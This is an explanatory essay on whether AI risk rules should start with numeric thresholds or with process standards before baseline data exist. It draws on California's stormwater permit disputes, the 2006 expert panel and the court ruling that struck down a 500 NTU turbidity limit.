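# Numeric thresholds or process standards for AI risk before baseline data exist

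## The question and the kinds of rule it compares

Governments and AI companies use thresholds to decide when an AI system needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. A threshold is a value chosen in advance for some quantity, and whoever exceeds it takes on extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "simple decision rule". The rule is simple once the value is chosen, but choosing it is hard when nobody has measured what is normal.

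Suppose a regulator must decide today whether an AI company has to act when confirmed misuse of its model passes some rate. The misuse rate is the number of confirmed harmful uses divided by all uses over a stated period, so 40 confirmed cases in two million conversations in a month make a rate of 2 per 100,000. Nobody knows the current rate across the industry. If the regulator picks 10 per 100,000 and the normal rate is 1, misuse can grow almost tenfold before the rule requires anything. If the normal rate is 50, the typical company is over the limit on the day the rule takes effect. Alternatively, the regulator could require companies to count misuse by a common method, keep records and review their safeguards, then choose the number in a year or two. Until then, no misuse rate, however high, would by itself require a company to act.

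The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state environmental agencies have argued over the same choice since at least 1990 when regulating stormwater, the rain and snowmelt that wash pollutants off streets, factory yards and building sites.

### Terms

Most of the examples below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | AI example | Water example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | A number whose exceedance is itself a violation | A company with more than 10 confirmed misuses per 100,000 conversations breaks the rule | A building site whose runoff is cloudier than a stated figure breaks its permit |
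| Action level | A number whose exceedance is not a violation but obliges someone to investigate or correct | Above the same rate, the company must find the cause and fix it | Above the same cloudiness, the builder must inspect and repair the site's sediment controls |
| Process standard | A rule that requires procedures, such as assessing, testing, recording and reviewing, without fixing the result | The company must sample conversations, log misuse and review its safeguards every quarter | The builder must put up silt fences and inspect them after each storm |
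| Baseline | Measurements of how often or how strongly something occurs before a new rule or technology changes it, including its normal variation | A year of monthly misuse rates, all counted the same way | Several wet seasons of runoff samples from similar sites |
| Proxy | A quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not | Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model, stands in for its danger | One metal stands in for several chemically similar ones |
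| Capability threshold | A level of AI ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards | A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen needs tighter security | No exact counterpart; the nearest is a permit duty that depends on how much soil a builder disturbs, whatever the runoff contains |
| Risk threshold | A level of expected harm, meaning probability combined with severity, above which an activity is unacceptable | A release may not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount | A discharge may not raise the yearly chance of a large fish kill by more than a stated amount |

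The same figure can serve as a numeric limit or as an action level. If the figure is 10 per 100,000, a company at 11 has broken a limit, whatever the cause, but with an action level it breaks the rule only if it fails to take the required action. California's stormwater permits call these "numeric effluent limitations" and "numeric action levels", where effluent is the water that leaves a site. For building sites, the number often applies to turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, which inspectors measure in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU) and treat as a sign of sediment.

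Process standards in water permits are usually best management practices, which are prescribed or chosen control measures such as a screen over a pipe or a roof over stored materials. Federal rules allow a permit to rely on these practices where numeric limits are infeasible, according to EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010), a guide to the federal permit program, the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System.

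Turbidity is a proxy, and so are the quantities that most AI thresholds use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares training compute, capability and risk by how closely each relates to actual harm. A developer can forecast training compute before training begins, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Capabilities have to be tested and are more closely related to harm, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Regulators ultimately care about risk, but estimates of it are still unreliable. The paper therefore recommends using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger, with risk thresholds helping to set the capability thresholds.

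Other industries apply risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that aviation regulators can work from empirical data and well-understood kinds of failure. AI developers have no such history, and capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's from 2023 to 2026, have become the most common type in their safety policies. Even a well-chosen threshold quantity needs a usable definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

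Rules tied closely to harm can also be legally vulnerable. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four in March 2025 that EPA may not write permit terms that make the holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into, according to SCOTUSblog.

### What a baseline has to supply

US water law has a settled method for turning measurements into a defensible numeric limit, starting with the discharge permit. The Clean Water Act prohibits anyone from discharging a pollutant into US waters through a pipe, ditch or other "point source" without a permit from EPA or an authorized state. The permit lasts at most five years before renewal and generally caps the pollutant but lets the holder choose the technology. The holder samples its own discharge and reports the results and any violations. Because these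 reports are public, citizens can sue over violations on which the agencies have not acted, as EPA explains in *NPDES Permit Basics*. An individual permit covers one site, while a general permit sets common terms for many similar dischargers, who usually join by filing a notice.

To set the cap for an industry, EPA picks a model treatment technology and gathers data from plants that run it well. It calculates their long-term average, then raises it to allow for variation. EPA's *Technical Development Document for the Final Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards*, written for a 2004 rule on meat and poultry plants, shows the arithmetic for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water. Nine poultry plants with suitable treatment had averages between 1.77 and 19.40 milligrams per liter, with a median of 7.0. The median plant had supplied only monthly summaries, so EPA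 used a plant close to the median that had individual readings. EPA multiplied that plant's long-term average of 7.98 by a variability factor of 3.25 to get a daily limit of 26 milligrams per liter, and by a factor of 1.96 to get a limit of 16 for the monthly average.

EPA needed more from the data than the typical value, 7.98. It also needed the spread of the readings, which determines the factor of 3.25, because it sets the daily limit at an estimate of the 99th percentile, the level that 99 of every 100 daily readings would stay under. (For monthly averages it uses the 95th.) A limit at the average would put a well-run plant in violation on many ordinary days. Setting a limit on a misuse rate also requires knowing the spread. A month at twice the usual rate may reflect a new kind of attack or just ordinary variation, and a regulator needs data from a run of earlier months to tell which.

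The measuring method also introduces error. EPA's allowance covers variation from sampling, shipping, storage and laboratory analysis, and the agency cleans the data before calculating. It threw out one nitrogen reading of 2,934 milligrams per liter as a probable typing error. Methods for counting misuse are much less settled than methods for measuring nitrogen. A company that installs a better detector will confirm more cases even if its users behave as before, so a rise in the rate can be a sign of improved detection.

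A baseline also has to show what available controls can achieve. EPA left out data from a plant's start-up months and from periods when treatment had broken down, because it wanted to measure how good equipment performs when it is working properly. The AI equivalent would be the misuse rate that a company with sound safeguards can maintain, which may be well below the industry average. If most companies' safeguards are weak, using the industry average as the baseline would make weak safeguards the standard.

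For AI, it is also hard to decide what the baseline should include. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues hold that somebody has to estimate the existing risk before defining the threshold. But it is unclear whether "existing" risk means the risk without AI or the risk with today's models, and whether a company should count its competitors' models. If each company measures its contribution against a baseline that its rivals keep raising, all of them can report small increases while the total risk grows.

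### The case for numbers first and the case for process first

People who want a numeric threshold first worry that companies will otherwise judge the risk once a product is ready and much of the money is spent. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and setting the threshold earlier leaves less room for that. It also gives developers time to build safeguards against biological or advanced cyber misuse, which may take long, and the Frontier Model Forum wants thresholds in place before development for this reason. A number gives outsiders something to check. In California's stormwater disputes, environmental groups asked for numeric limits because nobody could say objectively whether a site was complying with its permit. Bommasani and colleagues similarly cite an AI rule in New York to warn that a rule may have little effect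 where companies alone decide whether it covers them. Leaving out the number doesn't avoid the choice, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not anyone wrote it down. These arguments are strongest where harm could be sudden. A regulator can wait for baseline data on spam, but waiting for it on mass-casualty attacks would mean waiting for the events the rule exists to prevent, so a rough threshold based on expert judgment is better than none.

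Those who want procedures first reply that a number set without a baseline is a guess that companies must legally follow. Koessler and colleagues, who favor thresholds, concede that AI has produced little incident data and that risk estimates therefore rely on modeling and expert opinion. If the guess is too high, the rule permits everything below it. Even EPA's carefully built daily limit for poultry plants is more than three times the model plant's average, and the agency needs a monthly limit to stop plants from staying just under the daily one. Companies can also game numbers. They can exploit the uncertainty in a risk estimate to get a favorable result, or lower a measured misuse rate by looking less hard for cases. Thresholds are slow to revise, while the proxies they rely on can quickly become outdated, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want rules that let policymakers replace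 the metric as well as the value. A court may also strike down an early number. Industry challenges to EPA's percentile method failed in 1989 and 2002, but EPA could point to the record of well-run plants, and a regulator who picks a figure before any measurement has no such record. Procedures can help build one. Mandatory incident reports, for instance, would let regulators learn of harms that nobody had thought to list.

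### Why stormwater is useful evidence

Stormwater has more in common with AI misuse than ordinary factory wastewater does. It comes from a great many sites when it rains, carrying whatever lay on the ground, some of it from neighboring land. In *Storm Water Panel Recommendations to the California State Water Resources Control Board*, the report of California's expert panel on stormwater limits, Currier, Minton and colleagues (2006) note that it is not uncommon for the standard deviation of readings to be about as large as their average or larger (a coefficient of variation near 1 or higher). Regulators had some early data on city runoff, because EPA had sampled 2,300 storms in 28 metropolitan areas between 1979 and 1983. But for most kinds of industrial site, the monitoring required by California's permit had still not produced a reliable database by 2006, because sites monitored inconsistently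 or ignored the requirement. Since then, permit writers have tried limits, action levels and required practices, and the results are on public record.

That record applies only partly to AI, and one reason is that AI changes faster. A county's soils and storms change slowly, so ten years of samples can still describe its street runoff. An AI company may replace its model several times while a regulator collects one year of misuse data, and the people misusing it adapt too. A number set early can therefore go out of date, and so can a baseline measured over a year.

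The other reason is that the harms differ in how reversible they are. Stormwater does some lasting damage, for example to stream channels and sediments, but the damage is mostly local and gradual. The next storm brings another reading, and a regulator who set a number too high can lower it in the next permit. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. A misuse rate can cover both a bad month of spam, which leaves time to correct the rule, and an attack with an engineered pathogen, which may not.

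## California's 2006 expert panel on stormwater limits

The dispute over numeric limits in California's stormwater permits dates back to the first permits. In 1990 regional regulators issued permits for the storm drains of Santa Clara County and Los Angeles County, and opponents appealed, mainly because the permits contained no numeric limits. The State Water Resources Control Board ruled that such limits were not feasible at the time and that the counties could meet water-quality standards through best management practices. Afterward, regional regulators typically left numeric limits out of stormwater permits, as Currier and colleagues recount in the panel's report.

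A 2004 draft of the stormwater permit for industrial sites had no numeric limits, and environmental groups objected that without them nobody could check compliance. Staff at the California State Water Resources Control Board then added "benchmarks", reference concentrations taken from an EPA permit. Environmental groups thought the benchmarks did not go far enough, while dischargers expected them to become limits in practice, according to the Board's *Status Update on the Efforts of the Storm Water Panel* (2006). The new permit stalled, and the Board's managers told staff to convene a panel of stormwater experts.

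Dischargers partly conceded that numeric limits would make compliance easier to check. But they argued that limits suited to sewage plants or factory wastewater would not suit storms, which are intermittent, and that some of the pollution in storm drains came from land they didn't control.

The Board asked whether it was "technically feasible to establish numeric effluent limitations, or some other quantifiable limit" in permits for cities, construction sites and industry. It also asked how to derive the numbers, what data this would require, and whether dischargers could afford to comply. Staff invited ten people and eight accepted. Most were engineers from universities and consulting firms, and one was an EPA analyst who spoke only for himself. The panel heard both sides in public in September 2005 and delivered its report in June 2006.

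### A different answer for each kind of site

The panel found it "not feasible at this time" to set enforceable limits for city storm drains. The Board had said much the same when it ruled on the first permits. By 2006 some cities had monitored their runoff for ten years or more, but researchers had not yet linked a control's design to the quality of the water leaving it. Most existing neighborhoods had no treatment facility and relied on other measures, whose effect on runoff was largely unknown. The panel considered it basically impossible to set a limit for those areas.

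The panel found numeric limits feasible for large building sites, provided the builder used active treatment, which involves holding the runoff on site, adding a polymer that makes fine particles clump together, settling or filtering out the clumps, and releasing the water slowly. Builders in several states had used such systems since 1995 and consistently produced water below 10 NTU. The limit California later tried on building sites was 500 NTU, fifty times as high. Ordinary erosion and sediment controls gave results too variable for a limit. The panel therefore recommended action levels for small sites, where active treatment might cost too much, and for sites where the builder could not use chemicals.

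The panel had many reservations about its finding that limits were technically feasible. The treated water had proved toxic at some locations, though not at the vast majority, and an equipment failure could release a large dose of polymer. A year-round limit could also give builders less reason to avoid the rainy season, since those who work only in the dry summer would face the same limit as those who dig through the winter. The panel therefore suggested holding summer-only sites to action levels. Its remit did not cover whether limits were prudent or necessary, only whether they were technically feasible.

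The panel considered numeric limits feasible for some categories of industry. Firms control their own sites and can move work under a roof, change materials or install treatment, and many of these methods dated back to the 1980s. The panel recommended setting limits industry by industry, based on what the best available technology could achieve, and giving firms time to comply, as regulators had done with factory wastewater in the 1970s. This requires reliable data on what each industry discharges and how well its controls work, which the existing permit had not produced for most categories. Part of the problem was that firms had to measure acidity, conductivity, suspended solids, and either organic carbon or oil and grease, but the panel wanted them to test for heavy metals where their work was likely to release them. Data too sparse to set a limit might still support an action level, and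 California's next industrial permit used action levels while regulators gathered more data.

These sites differed more in the evidence about their controls than in the danger of their runoff. Active treatment had produced consistent readings for a decade, while a city detention pond had not.

### Why storm readings resist a limit

Suppose a storm drain has copper readings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 micrograms per liter in five storms. The average is 10 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 11, so the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by average) is about 1.1, which is not unusual for stormwater. A factory pipe with readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 has the same average but a coefficient of only 0.16. Under a limit of 15, the factory always complies, while the drain exceeds it in one storm out of five even though nobody there did anything differently. The regulator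 could raise the limit to 35, but then a drain that discharged 30 in every storm would also comply.

Currier and colleagues saw few ways to reduce this variation. Location and land use explain more of it than any other factor, and the length of the dry spell before a storm also matters for some pollutants. In heavily paved areas, runoff from the first part of a storm often has the highest pollutant concentrations. An inspector who samples one outfall during one storm learns little about the other outfalls or the next storm.

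The statistician Gary Lorden (2006), in *Presentation to SWRCB*, worked out how much sampling this requires. At three outfalls the median copper reading was about 3 micrograms per liter, but the highest readings were 55, 12 and 39. (His slide gives the unit as milligrams, evidently by mistake.) Regulators often estimate how frequently high readings will occur by assuming that the data follow a skewed curve called the lognormal distribution. If that curve had fitted the first outfall, a maximum of 55 or more would have had a probability of 3 in 1,000. Without a reliable curve, regulators can only count exceedances. Showing with 95% confidence that a site exceeds a limit no more than 5% of the time takes, for example, 153 samples with at most three exceedances. A site that sampled ten storms a year would need about fifteen years to collect that many.

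To have a 90% chance of passing that test, the site would also have to be much cleaner than the rule requires, with a true exceedance rate of about 1.1%. Lorden called this the "Caesar's wife" effect, after the woman who had to be above suspicion. He was a consultant, and the oil industry later attached one of his letters to its own comments, but his arithmetic is correct. It assumes that the site has to prove its own compliance. If the regulator had to prove a violation instead, having few samples would help noncompliant sites pass.

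Storm runoff can carry a lot of sediment even where nothing has been built. In Emerald Creek on the Newport Coast, upstream of all development, it has carried more than 5,000 milligrams of sediment per liter. Under a much lower statewide limit, a builder there would have to release cleaner water than the creek carries. The panel warned that very clear treated water can also be a problem for a stream. It wanted action levels to vary with climate, soil and slope, though it doubted that the agency had the resources to measure natural levels everywhere.

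Storm size also complicates numeric limits. Engineers design a pond or filter for a storm of a certain volume, and storms exceed that volume several times a year or more. The panel held that cities should not be responsible for pollutant removal in larger storms. A numeric rule therefore has to define which storms it covers, and dischargers have an obvious interest in that definition.

Even for ordinary storms, engineers could not design a control that was certain to meet a target concentration, except perhaps for suspended solids in some ponds and filters. They usually judged a control by the percentage of pollutant it removed, which depends on how dirty the incoming water is. A pond that lowers a pollutant's concentration from 100 units to 20 removes 80% of it. If the incoming concentration is 25 and the pond still releases water at 20, it removes only 20%, although the stream receives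 water of the same quality. An international database of more than 250 studies let engineers estimate the average concentration leaving each type of control, and its spread, but these estimates were not firm enough to enforce as limits.

### Three ways to derive an action level

Where a limit was not feasible, the panel proposed an action level, an "upset" value set clearly above normal variation. It was meant to identify "bad actor" areas, where runoff was bad enough that almost everyone would agree on the need to act.

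One way to choose the value is by consensus, with the parties agreeing on a concentration that is plainly unacceptable. The panel's example was an average of 100 micrograms of dissolved copper per liter. Of the three methods, this is the only one a regulator can use without a dataset, but the resulting number is very lenient. The highest reading at Lorden's three outfalls was 55, and he compared the readings with a water-quality objective of 14. If his figures measure the same form of copper, an action level of 100 would have flagged none of the outfalls, although two of them had exceeded the objective.

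The other two methods start from many samples, taken in many storms at many places. In the first, the regulator ranks the readings, sets the level at, say, the 90th percentile, and requires action wherever readings are consistently in the top tenth. In the second, the regulator sets the level at the mean plus two standard deviations. That is three times the mean when the coefficient of variation is 1, and about 33 for the invented storm drain above, which is higher than any of its five readings. A percentile is the safer choice for data like Lorden's because a few extreme storms hardly change it, while they can raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Both methods require action only when high readings are consistent, so a city would not have to act after a single bad storm.

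The choice of dataset matters as much as the formula. For new development, the panel recommended the international database, possibly screened for well-designed controls, so that the level would reflect what good practice achieves. For built-up areas, it suggested local monitoring records, pooled California data or a national database. Local records contain fewer samples, but a city can update them every year or at every permit renewal, while the national database might not be updated for a long time.

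Updating action levels matters because when a level is set at the 90th percentile of existing runoff, nine-tenths of that runoff counts as acceptable, however dirty it is. The panel expected the levels to fall over time as cities dealt with the worst areas and cleaner readings entered the data, and it suggested that regulators might also drop older data. A level will fall only if cities act on exceedances and someone recalculates it.

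### Why the practice-based rules were failing

The panel was just as critical of California's existing rules. It attributed the problems in cities largely to incentives. Permitting agencies approved stormwater controls but generally weren't accountable for how well they worked, so they gave developers wide freedom over type and design. Developers weren't accountable for performance either, and chose designs that saved money or land, or that made the permit easier to get. After construction, upkeep generally fell to homeowners' associations and commercial maintenance staff, who had no training for it. Hardly any controls had to meet a long-term performance standard, so owners typically maintained them for appearance. Currier and colleagues called inadequate maintenance "a near certainty". Even public agencies often lacked the resources to maintain their own facilities, and mostly worked on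 them when something clogged.

The design requirements were weak too. Agencies had rarely based them on which treatment process would remove the pollutants of concern, given the form those pollutants take and how the water arrives. A settling pond, for example, can remove much of the copper stuck to particles but very little dissolved copper. California's handbooks left most such choices to the designer. On building sites, contractors, inspectors and the people who wrote the pollution plans were not required to have any training or certification.

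Much of the damage also came from the extra water that runs off pavement, which neither the practices nor a concentration limit addressed. Development raises annual runoff from 12 millimeters to 124 in Fort Collins, Colorado, and from 36 to 500 in Atlanta. The extra flow can erode stream channels and destroy habitat even if the water is clean. The panel also listed contaminated sediment, trash and heat as harms, and noted that the pollutants regulators usually limit may not be the cause of a stream's damage.

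The panel recommended a stricter process standard for cities. The state would turn its guidance handbook into a manual of binding design criteria. Each facility would need a maintenance plan that set out what to do and when, named a legally accountable party and estimated the facility's lifetime cost. Inspectors would use a checklist. An owner who met the design criteria and followed the plan would be treated as having achieved the target concentration. If the owner defaulted, the cost estimate would help determine what it owed to whoever took over. Where the receiving water was already impaired, the builder would have to use the controls that produced the lowest practicable concentrations.

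This gives an inspector something definite to check without sampling every storm, but it relies on published performance figures. If those figures are too optimistic, or don't hold in California's climate, every owner can comply while the streams stay polluted, and inspectors won't detect it from the checklist. Someone still has to measure the water leaving a sample of well-built facilities, which is the research the panel said was missing.

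### The comment letters

The California State Water Resources Control Board held workshops in July 2006 and took written comments until September 1. Its index of the letters, *Feasibility of Numeric Limits in Storm Water Permits*, lists commenters including city governments, food processors, Boeing and the US Navy.

Environmental groups took the panel's findings as proof that the stormwater program was broken. They agreed that monitoring was poor but denied that this prevented limits. They argued that a regulator can base a limit on how well treatment equipment performs without first surveying what every site discharges, and that poor monitoring mainly makes it harder to tell who is complying. They wanted limits for building sites immediately, for the ten highest-risk industrial sectors within three years, and for cities in stages after five and ten years. Their argument is strong for active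 treatment, where performance data existed, but weaker for city ponds, which nobody could yet design to meet a target. They also objected that all three methods for deriving action levels assumed existing controls were adequate. In response to the hope that practice-based rules would cause less conflict, they pointed out that cities and builders had repeatedly sued over those too.

Business groups attacked the panel from the other side. They said its criticism of existing practice was opinion, since the panel had done no fieldwork, and that a high reading in such variable data might not indicate whether a control was failing. The second complaint is a stronger objection to a rule triggered by one sample than to the panel's version, which requires readings to exceed the threshold consistently.

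Bill Busath, chair of the California Stormwater Quality Association (CASQA), accepted action levels only as a way for cities to find the worst problems, such as illegal connections to a storm drain. An exceedance should lead to follow-up, he argued, and never be a basis for enforcement. CASQA also wanted the Board to direct regional regulators not to attempt numeric limits for cities until the necessary research and data existed. It criticized the panel for focusing on treatment, ignoring source control (measures that keep pollutants out of runoff), and saying little about cost.

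The Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA) hired a consultancy, Flow Science, which estimated how long each kind of number would take to develop. Flow Science engineer Susan Paulsen estimated that an action level would take up to three years where data already existed and three or more where they did not. A limit based on what technology can achieve would take at least four to six years, including two or three to collect data, and a limit based on the condition of the receiving water would take at least seven to ten. Oil companies had a reason to make the wait look long, but the environmental groups' own timetable for cities was similar, at five to ten years. In its 2007 comments on a draft construction permit, WSPA opposed the proposed limits on active treatment and endorsed action levels as a way to learn and gather data.

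The San Francisco Bay Regional Water Board had spent more than a decade enforcing practice-based permits. In its letter, which the index lists under Bruce Wolfe, the board reported that this approach had not demonstrably reduced pollutants in city runoff. The construction permit did not define how much control was enough, so careless builders could claim compliance while discharging polluted water, and careful ones could not tell when they had done enough. The board supported using action levels to collect better information and eventually set limits. Unlike CASQA, it wanted the levels enforced, so that a discharger who exceeded one and responded poorly or not at all would face penalties or other action. It proposed matching the duty to the evidence, so that exceeding a well-supported level would trigger things a discharger "shall do" and exceeding an uncertain one would trigger things it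 "should do".

The same letter raised a problem with any standard based on current performance. If the standard tightens whenever dischargers improve, cities that perform well face stricter demands than cities that perform poorly, and they lose their reason to improve. The regional board's answer was to use such standards only as interim steps toward a fixed final limit. The panel's falling action levels are open to the same objection, at least where a city's level comes from its own records.

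G. Fred Lee (2006), a consultant who had studied urban runoff since the 1960s, agreed with the panel about badly designed controls but worried that action levels would draw attention away from actual harm. In southern San Francisco Bay, copper had exceeded a standard derived from worst-case national criteria, yet local studies found that the copper was in a nontoxic form. Meanwhile, newer pesticides called pyrethroids were making sediment toxic in California's streams, and monitoring programs typically did not look for chemicals that had no standard. Lee feared that once a city had an action level for copper, its stormwater managers could tell the council there was no need to pay for studies of what was damaging the water.

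## Two turbidity limits for construction sites and why both were dropped

California adopted its first statewide turbidity limit for ordinary building sites in September 2009, three years after its expert panel found such limits feasible only with active treatment. EPA issued a national limit that December. A judge struck down California's limit in December 2011, and EPA withdrew its own in March 2014. California and EPA both had too little data on how well the available controls worked.

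### California's three risk levels

The California permit took effect in July 2010 and sorted new building projects by risk. A builder first estimated how much soil the site would lose, based on local rainfall, soil type and the length and steepness of the slopes. The builder then checked whether the site drained into water that sediment had already damaged, or that cold-water, migrating or spawning fish depended on. Together, these results gave the risk level, according to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2011).

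| Risk level | Turbidity | pH | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | No number | No number | Required practices, visual inspections, and sampling for pollutants that inspectors can't see |
| 2 (medium) | Action level of 250 NTU | Action level: outside 6.5 to 8.5 | Everything in level 1, plus turbidity and pH sampling and a plan to protect bare soil before rain |
| 3 (high) | Action level of 250 NTU and limit of 500 NTU | The same action level, and a limit: outside 6.0 to 9.0 | Everything in level 2, plus sampling of the stream itself after some violations |

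The pH scale measures acidity, with 7 as neutral. Fresh concrete, mortar and lime push runoff well above 7.

A builder whose runoff exceeded 250 NTU had to add controls immediately and revise the site's pollution plan. The 500 NTU limit applied to a high-risk site's daily average. It did not apply during storms at least as large as the heaviest one-day rainfall expected in five years, because the Board accepted that ordinary controls could not handle them.

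The Board argued that the limits added no new obligation, because the previous permit already required builders to use the best conventional technology. It said the limits only marked the point at which an inspector could tell that a site had failed to do so. On that view, the extra cost was about $1,000 per site for a turbidity meter and a pH meter.

### How staff reached 500 NTU

The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Consideration of Proposed Amendments to the State Water Resources Control Board Order* (2012) reprints the staff's derivation, which used three sets of data.

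The first was a 2004 dataset on the sediment that rivers carry in California's 12 ecoregions, areas with similar geography and wildlife. At a high flow that recurs about every year and a half, the median concentration ranged from 36 milligrams per liter in one ecoregion to 5,150 in another. The statewide average, weighted by land area, was 1,633. Based on gauges on three rivers, staff assumed that 3 milligrams of sediment per liter correspond to 1 NTU, which gave 544 NTU. One ecoregion, covering 22% of the state, accounts for more than two-thirds of the statewide average. Without that ecoregion, the same calculation gives about 219 NTU.

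Staff then looked at cases from 2003 to 2009 in which regional regulators had sought to fine builders. The turbidity readings in those cases averaged 512 NTU, with a 95% confidence interval of 191 to 834. Staff tested whether the true average could be 500 NTU and found no significant evidence against it, but the same test would not have ruled out 200 or 800 either.

The Board's table lists 19 readings from seven sites, though the court took these figures to describe 19 sites. Thirteen of the readings came from a single development, Northstar Village. All but one of those were 290 NTU or less, while five of the other six sites had readings of 1,400 or more. No reading falls between 290 and 900, so inspectors measured nothing close to the average of 512. If each site counted once, the average would be about 1,190. The table also seems to be missing an entry, because the listed readings average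 537, while the published mean and interval fit the sample of 20 that staff mention in the text.

Staff also misread the confidence interval for the average, 191 to 834 NTU, as the range of turbidity in which a site would face a penalty. Such an interval measures how uncertain the average is and doesn't predict where individual readings will fall. Only one of the 19 readings lies inside this interval.

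The third source was published research on erosion controls, mainly Horner, Guedry and Kortenhof's 1990 study of highway construction in Washington State. Plots covered with wood-fiber mulch and germinated grass seed released water averaging 21 NTU, with a maximum of 73. Other materials gave results at or near 100 NTU. Staff thought that not every high-risk site in California could feasibly get below 100. Builders cannot always cover the soil, and water is easier to control on a test plot than on a whole site.

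From this evidence, staff concluded that the right limit lay between 100 and more than 1,700 NTU, and chose 500 as the most cost-effective value. The river and enforcement averages were both near 500, but this coincidence does not confirm the choice, because the first describes what rivers carry at high flow and the second describes what penalized builders discharged. Only the highway study measured how well controls worked, and its results were far lower.

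Staff acknowledged some of the weakness, writing that the limit might serve as an "interim performance standard" until more data came in. They also warned that a site could meet the limit and still harm a stream, since some waters in the San Diego region have a turbidity objective of 20 NTU.

### The ruling of December 2, 2011

Three building-industry groups sued. Their case depended on the Clean Water Act's distinction between limits based on what technology can achieve and limits based on the quality required of the receiving water. The Board had presented its numeric limits as technology-based. Because no federal turbidity standard for building sites was in force, the Board could rely on its "best professional judgment", but the Act still required it to determine how much pollution the best conventional technology could remove and to weigh factors such as cost and engineering.

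Judge Lloyd Connelly held that the Board had to at least identify the available technologies, gather data on how they perform under various site conditions, and derive a number consistent with those data. The Board had done too little of this for turbidity. The river data came from streams rather than from the water leaving building sites. The enforcement data did not include which controls the sites had used. The Washington study measured controls, but at three highway sites whose soil, rain and slopes might not represent California's.

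None of these data showed that available controls could keep California's varied sites at or below 500 NTU. The Board's claim that the limit required no more than earlier permits therefore lacked substantial evidence, and the limit was invalid. The judge accepted that a statewide permit could not prescribe the right controls for every site. But he reasoned that without performance data, builders could not choose controls with "reasonable assurance" that they would meet the limit. The Board also could not compare costs with benefits, because it didn't know which controls builders would have to buy.

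The pH limit failed for a similar reason, although its data came from California construction sites. Caltrans, the state transportation department, had sampled runoff at 27 highway construction sites between 1998 and 2002. Board staff took the average pH and set the limits three standard deviations above and below it, which gave a range of 6.0 to 9.0. Caltrans had recorded the controls at each site but had not analyzed their effect on the runoff. Caltrans pointed out to the Board that a reading outside the range could come from natural variation in soil and rain as easily as from poor controls.

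California's expert panel had suggested a similar formula for action levels, the mean plus two standard deviations. A reading above such a level is unusual, which is reason enough to inspect the site. But a technology-based limit requires evidence that the builder could have prevented the reading, which the formula doesn't provide.

The building groups did not challenge the action levels, and Connelly left them in force. In a footnote, he acknowledged the Board's concern about the shortage of data on how controls perform at working sites. He noted that medium- and high-risk sites would now collect such data as they monitored for the action levels, which apparently no earlier permit had required. The building groups had made the same point to the Board before it adopted the permit. The Board could therefore have issued the action levels alone in 2009 and derived a limit from the results.

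Connelly also upheld most of the permit's other requirements, including a ban on discharging debris, surveys of stream life before and after construction for large high-risk projects, and planning for runoff from the finished development.

### From limit to monitoring trigger

The Board removed the two limits in 2012 but kept their values for another purpose. Under the amended permit, a high-risk site that discharges directly into a stream at more than 500 NTU has to sample the stream, so 500 NTU became a second action level above the one at 250 NTU.

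Business groups objected that the Board was reusing a figure the court had just found unsupported. The California Council for Environmental and Economic Balance also worried that the public would regard any exceedance as wrongdoing. The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Response to Comments* (2012) answered that the triggers were benchmarks that prompted further action, and that exceeding one did not break any rule. This defense is reasonable because a poorly supported number does less damage when it leads to an extra water sample than when it leads to a fine, although CASQA complained that the sampling was expensive too.

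Three environmental groups wanted the Board to suspend the limits rather than delete them, and to adopt properly supported replacements within a year. They submitted studies on the cost and performance of controls, and argued that the evidence justified limits well below 500 NTU. The Board's staff agreed that numeric limits were the best way to check compliance, but replied that developing them was not feasible "at this time". They said they would reconsider as personnel and data became available. The Board set no date and did not specify how much data would be enough.

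One set of numeric limits stayed in force for sites with active treatment, as the California State Water Resources Control Board's *Construction General Permit Fact Sheet* confirms. CASQA gave the turbidity limit as 10 NTU and said it was based solely on the measured performance of active treatment systems. This limit was much stricter than the ones that were dropped, and it applied to the technology with the best performance record.

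### What the ruling did not decide

Connelly struck down the 500 NTU limit because the statute ties this kind of limit to attainable performance, and the Board had not done the required analysis. He did not find the number too strict or too lenient, and he left the building groups' claims of calculation errors unresolved. He allowed the Board to adopt a new limit once it had done the analysis.

If the Board had based its limit on the needs of the receiving water, it would have had to prove something different, and data on natural turbidity in streams would have been directly relevant. Likewise, a legislature could write an AI law that ties a limit to expected harm. The regulator would then need evidence about harm, and could lawfully set a limit that no company's safeguards had yet met. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that setting numeric limits early is bad policy in general.

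The judge's point about builders' choices does apply to AI. An AI company that must keep confirmed misuse below 10 per 100,000 conversations can't plan sensibly if nobody knows which safeguards achieve that rate. It may buy the wrong ones, or withdraw a useful product to be safe. A regulator might accept those drawbacks to prevent a catastrophe, but should consider them when deciding whether to set a limit.

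The first results from California's monitoring suggest that most sites could have met the limit on most days. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Construction and Development Point Source* (2012), a request for data published a month after the ruling, includes 735 daily averages that California builders reported between July 2010 and June 2011. The median was 42 NTU, less than a tenth of the limit, and the highest was 1,572 NTU.

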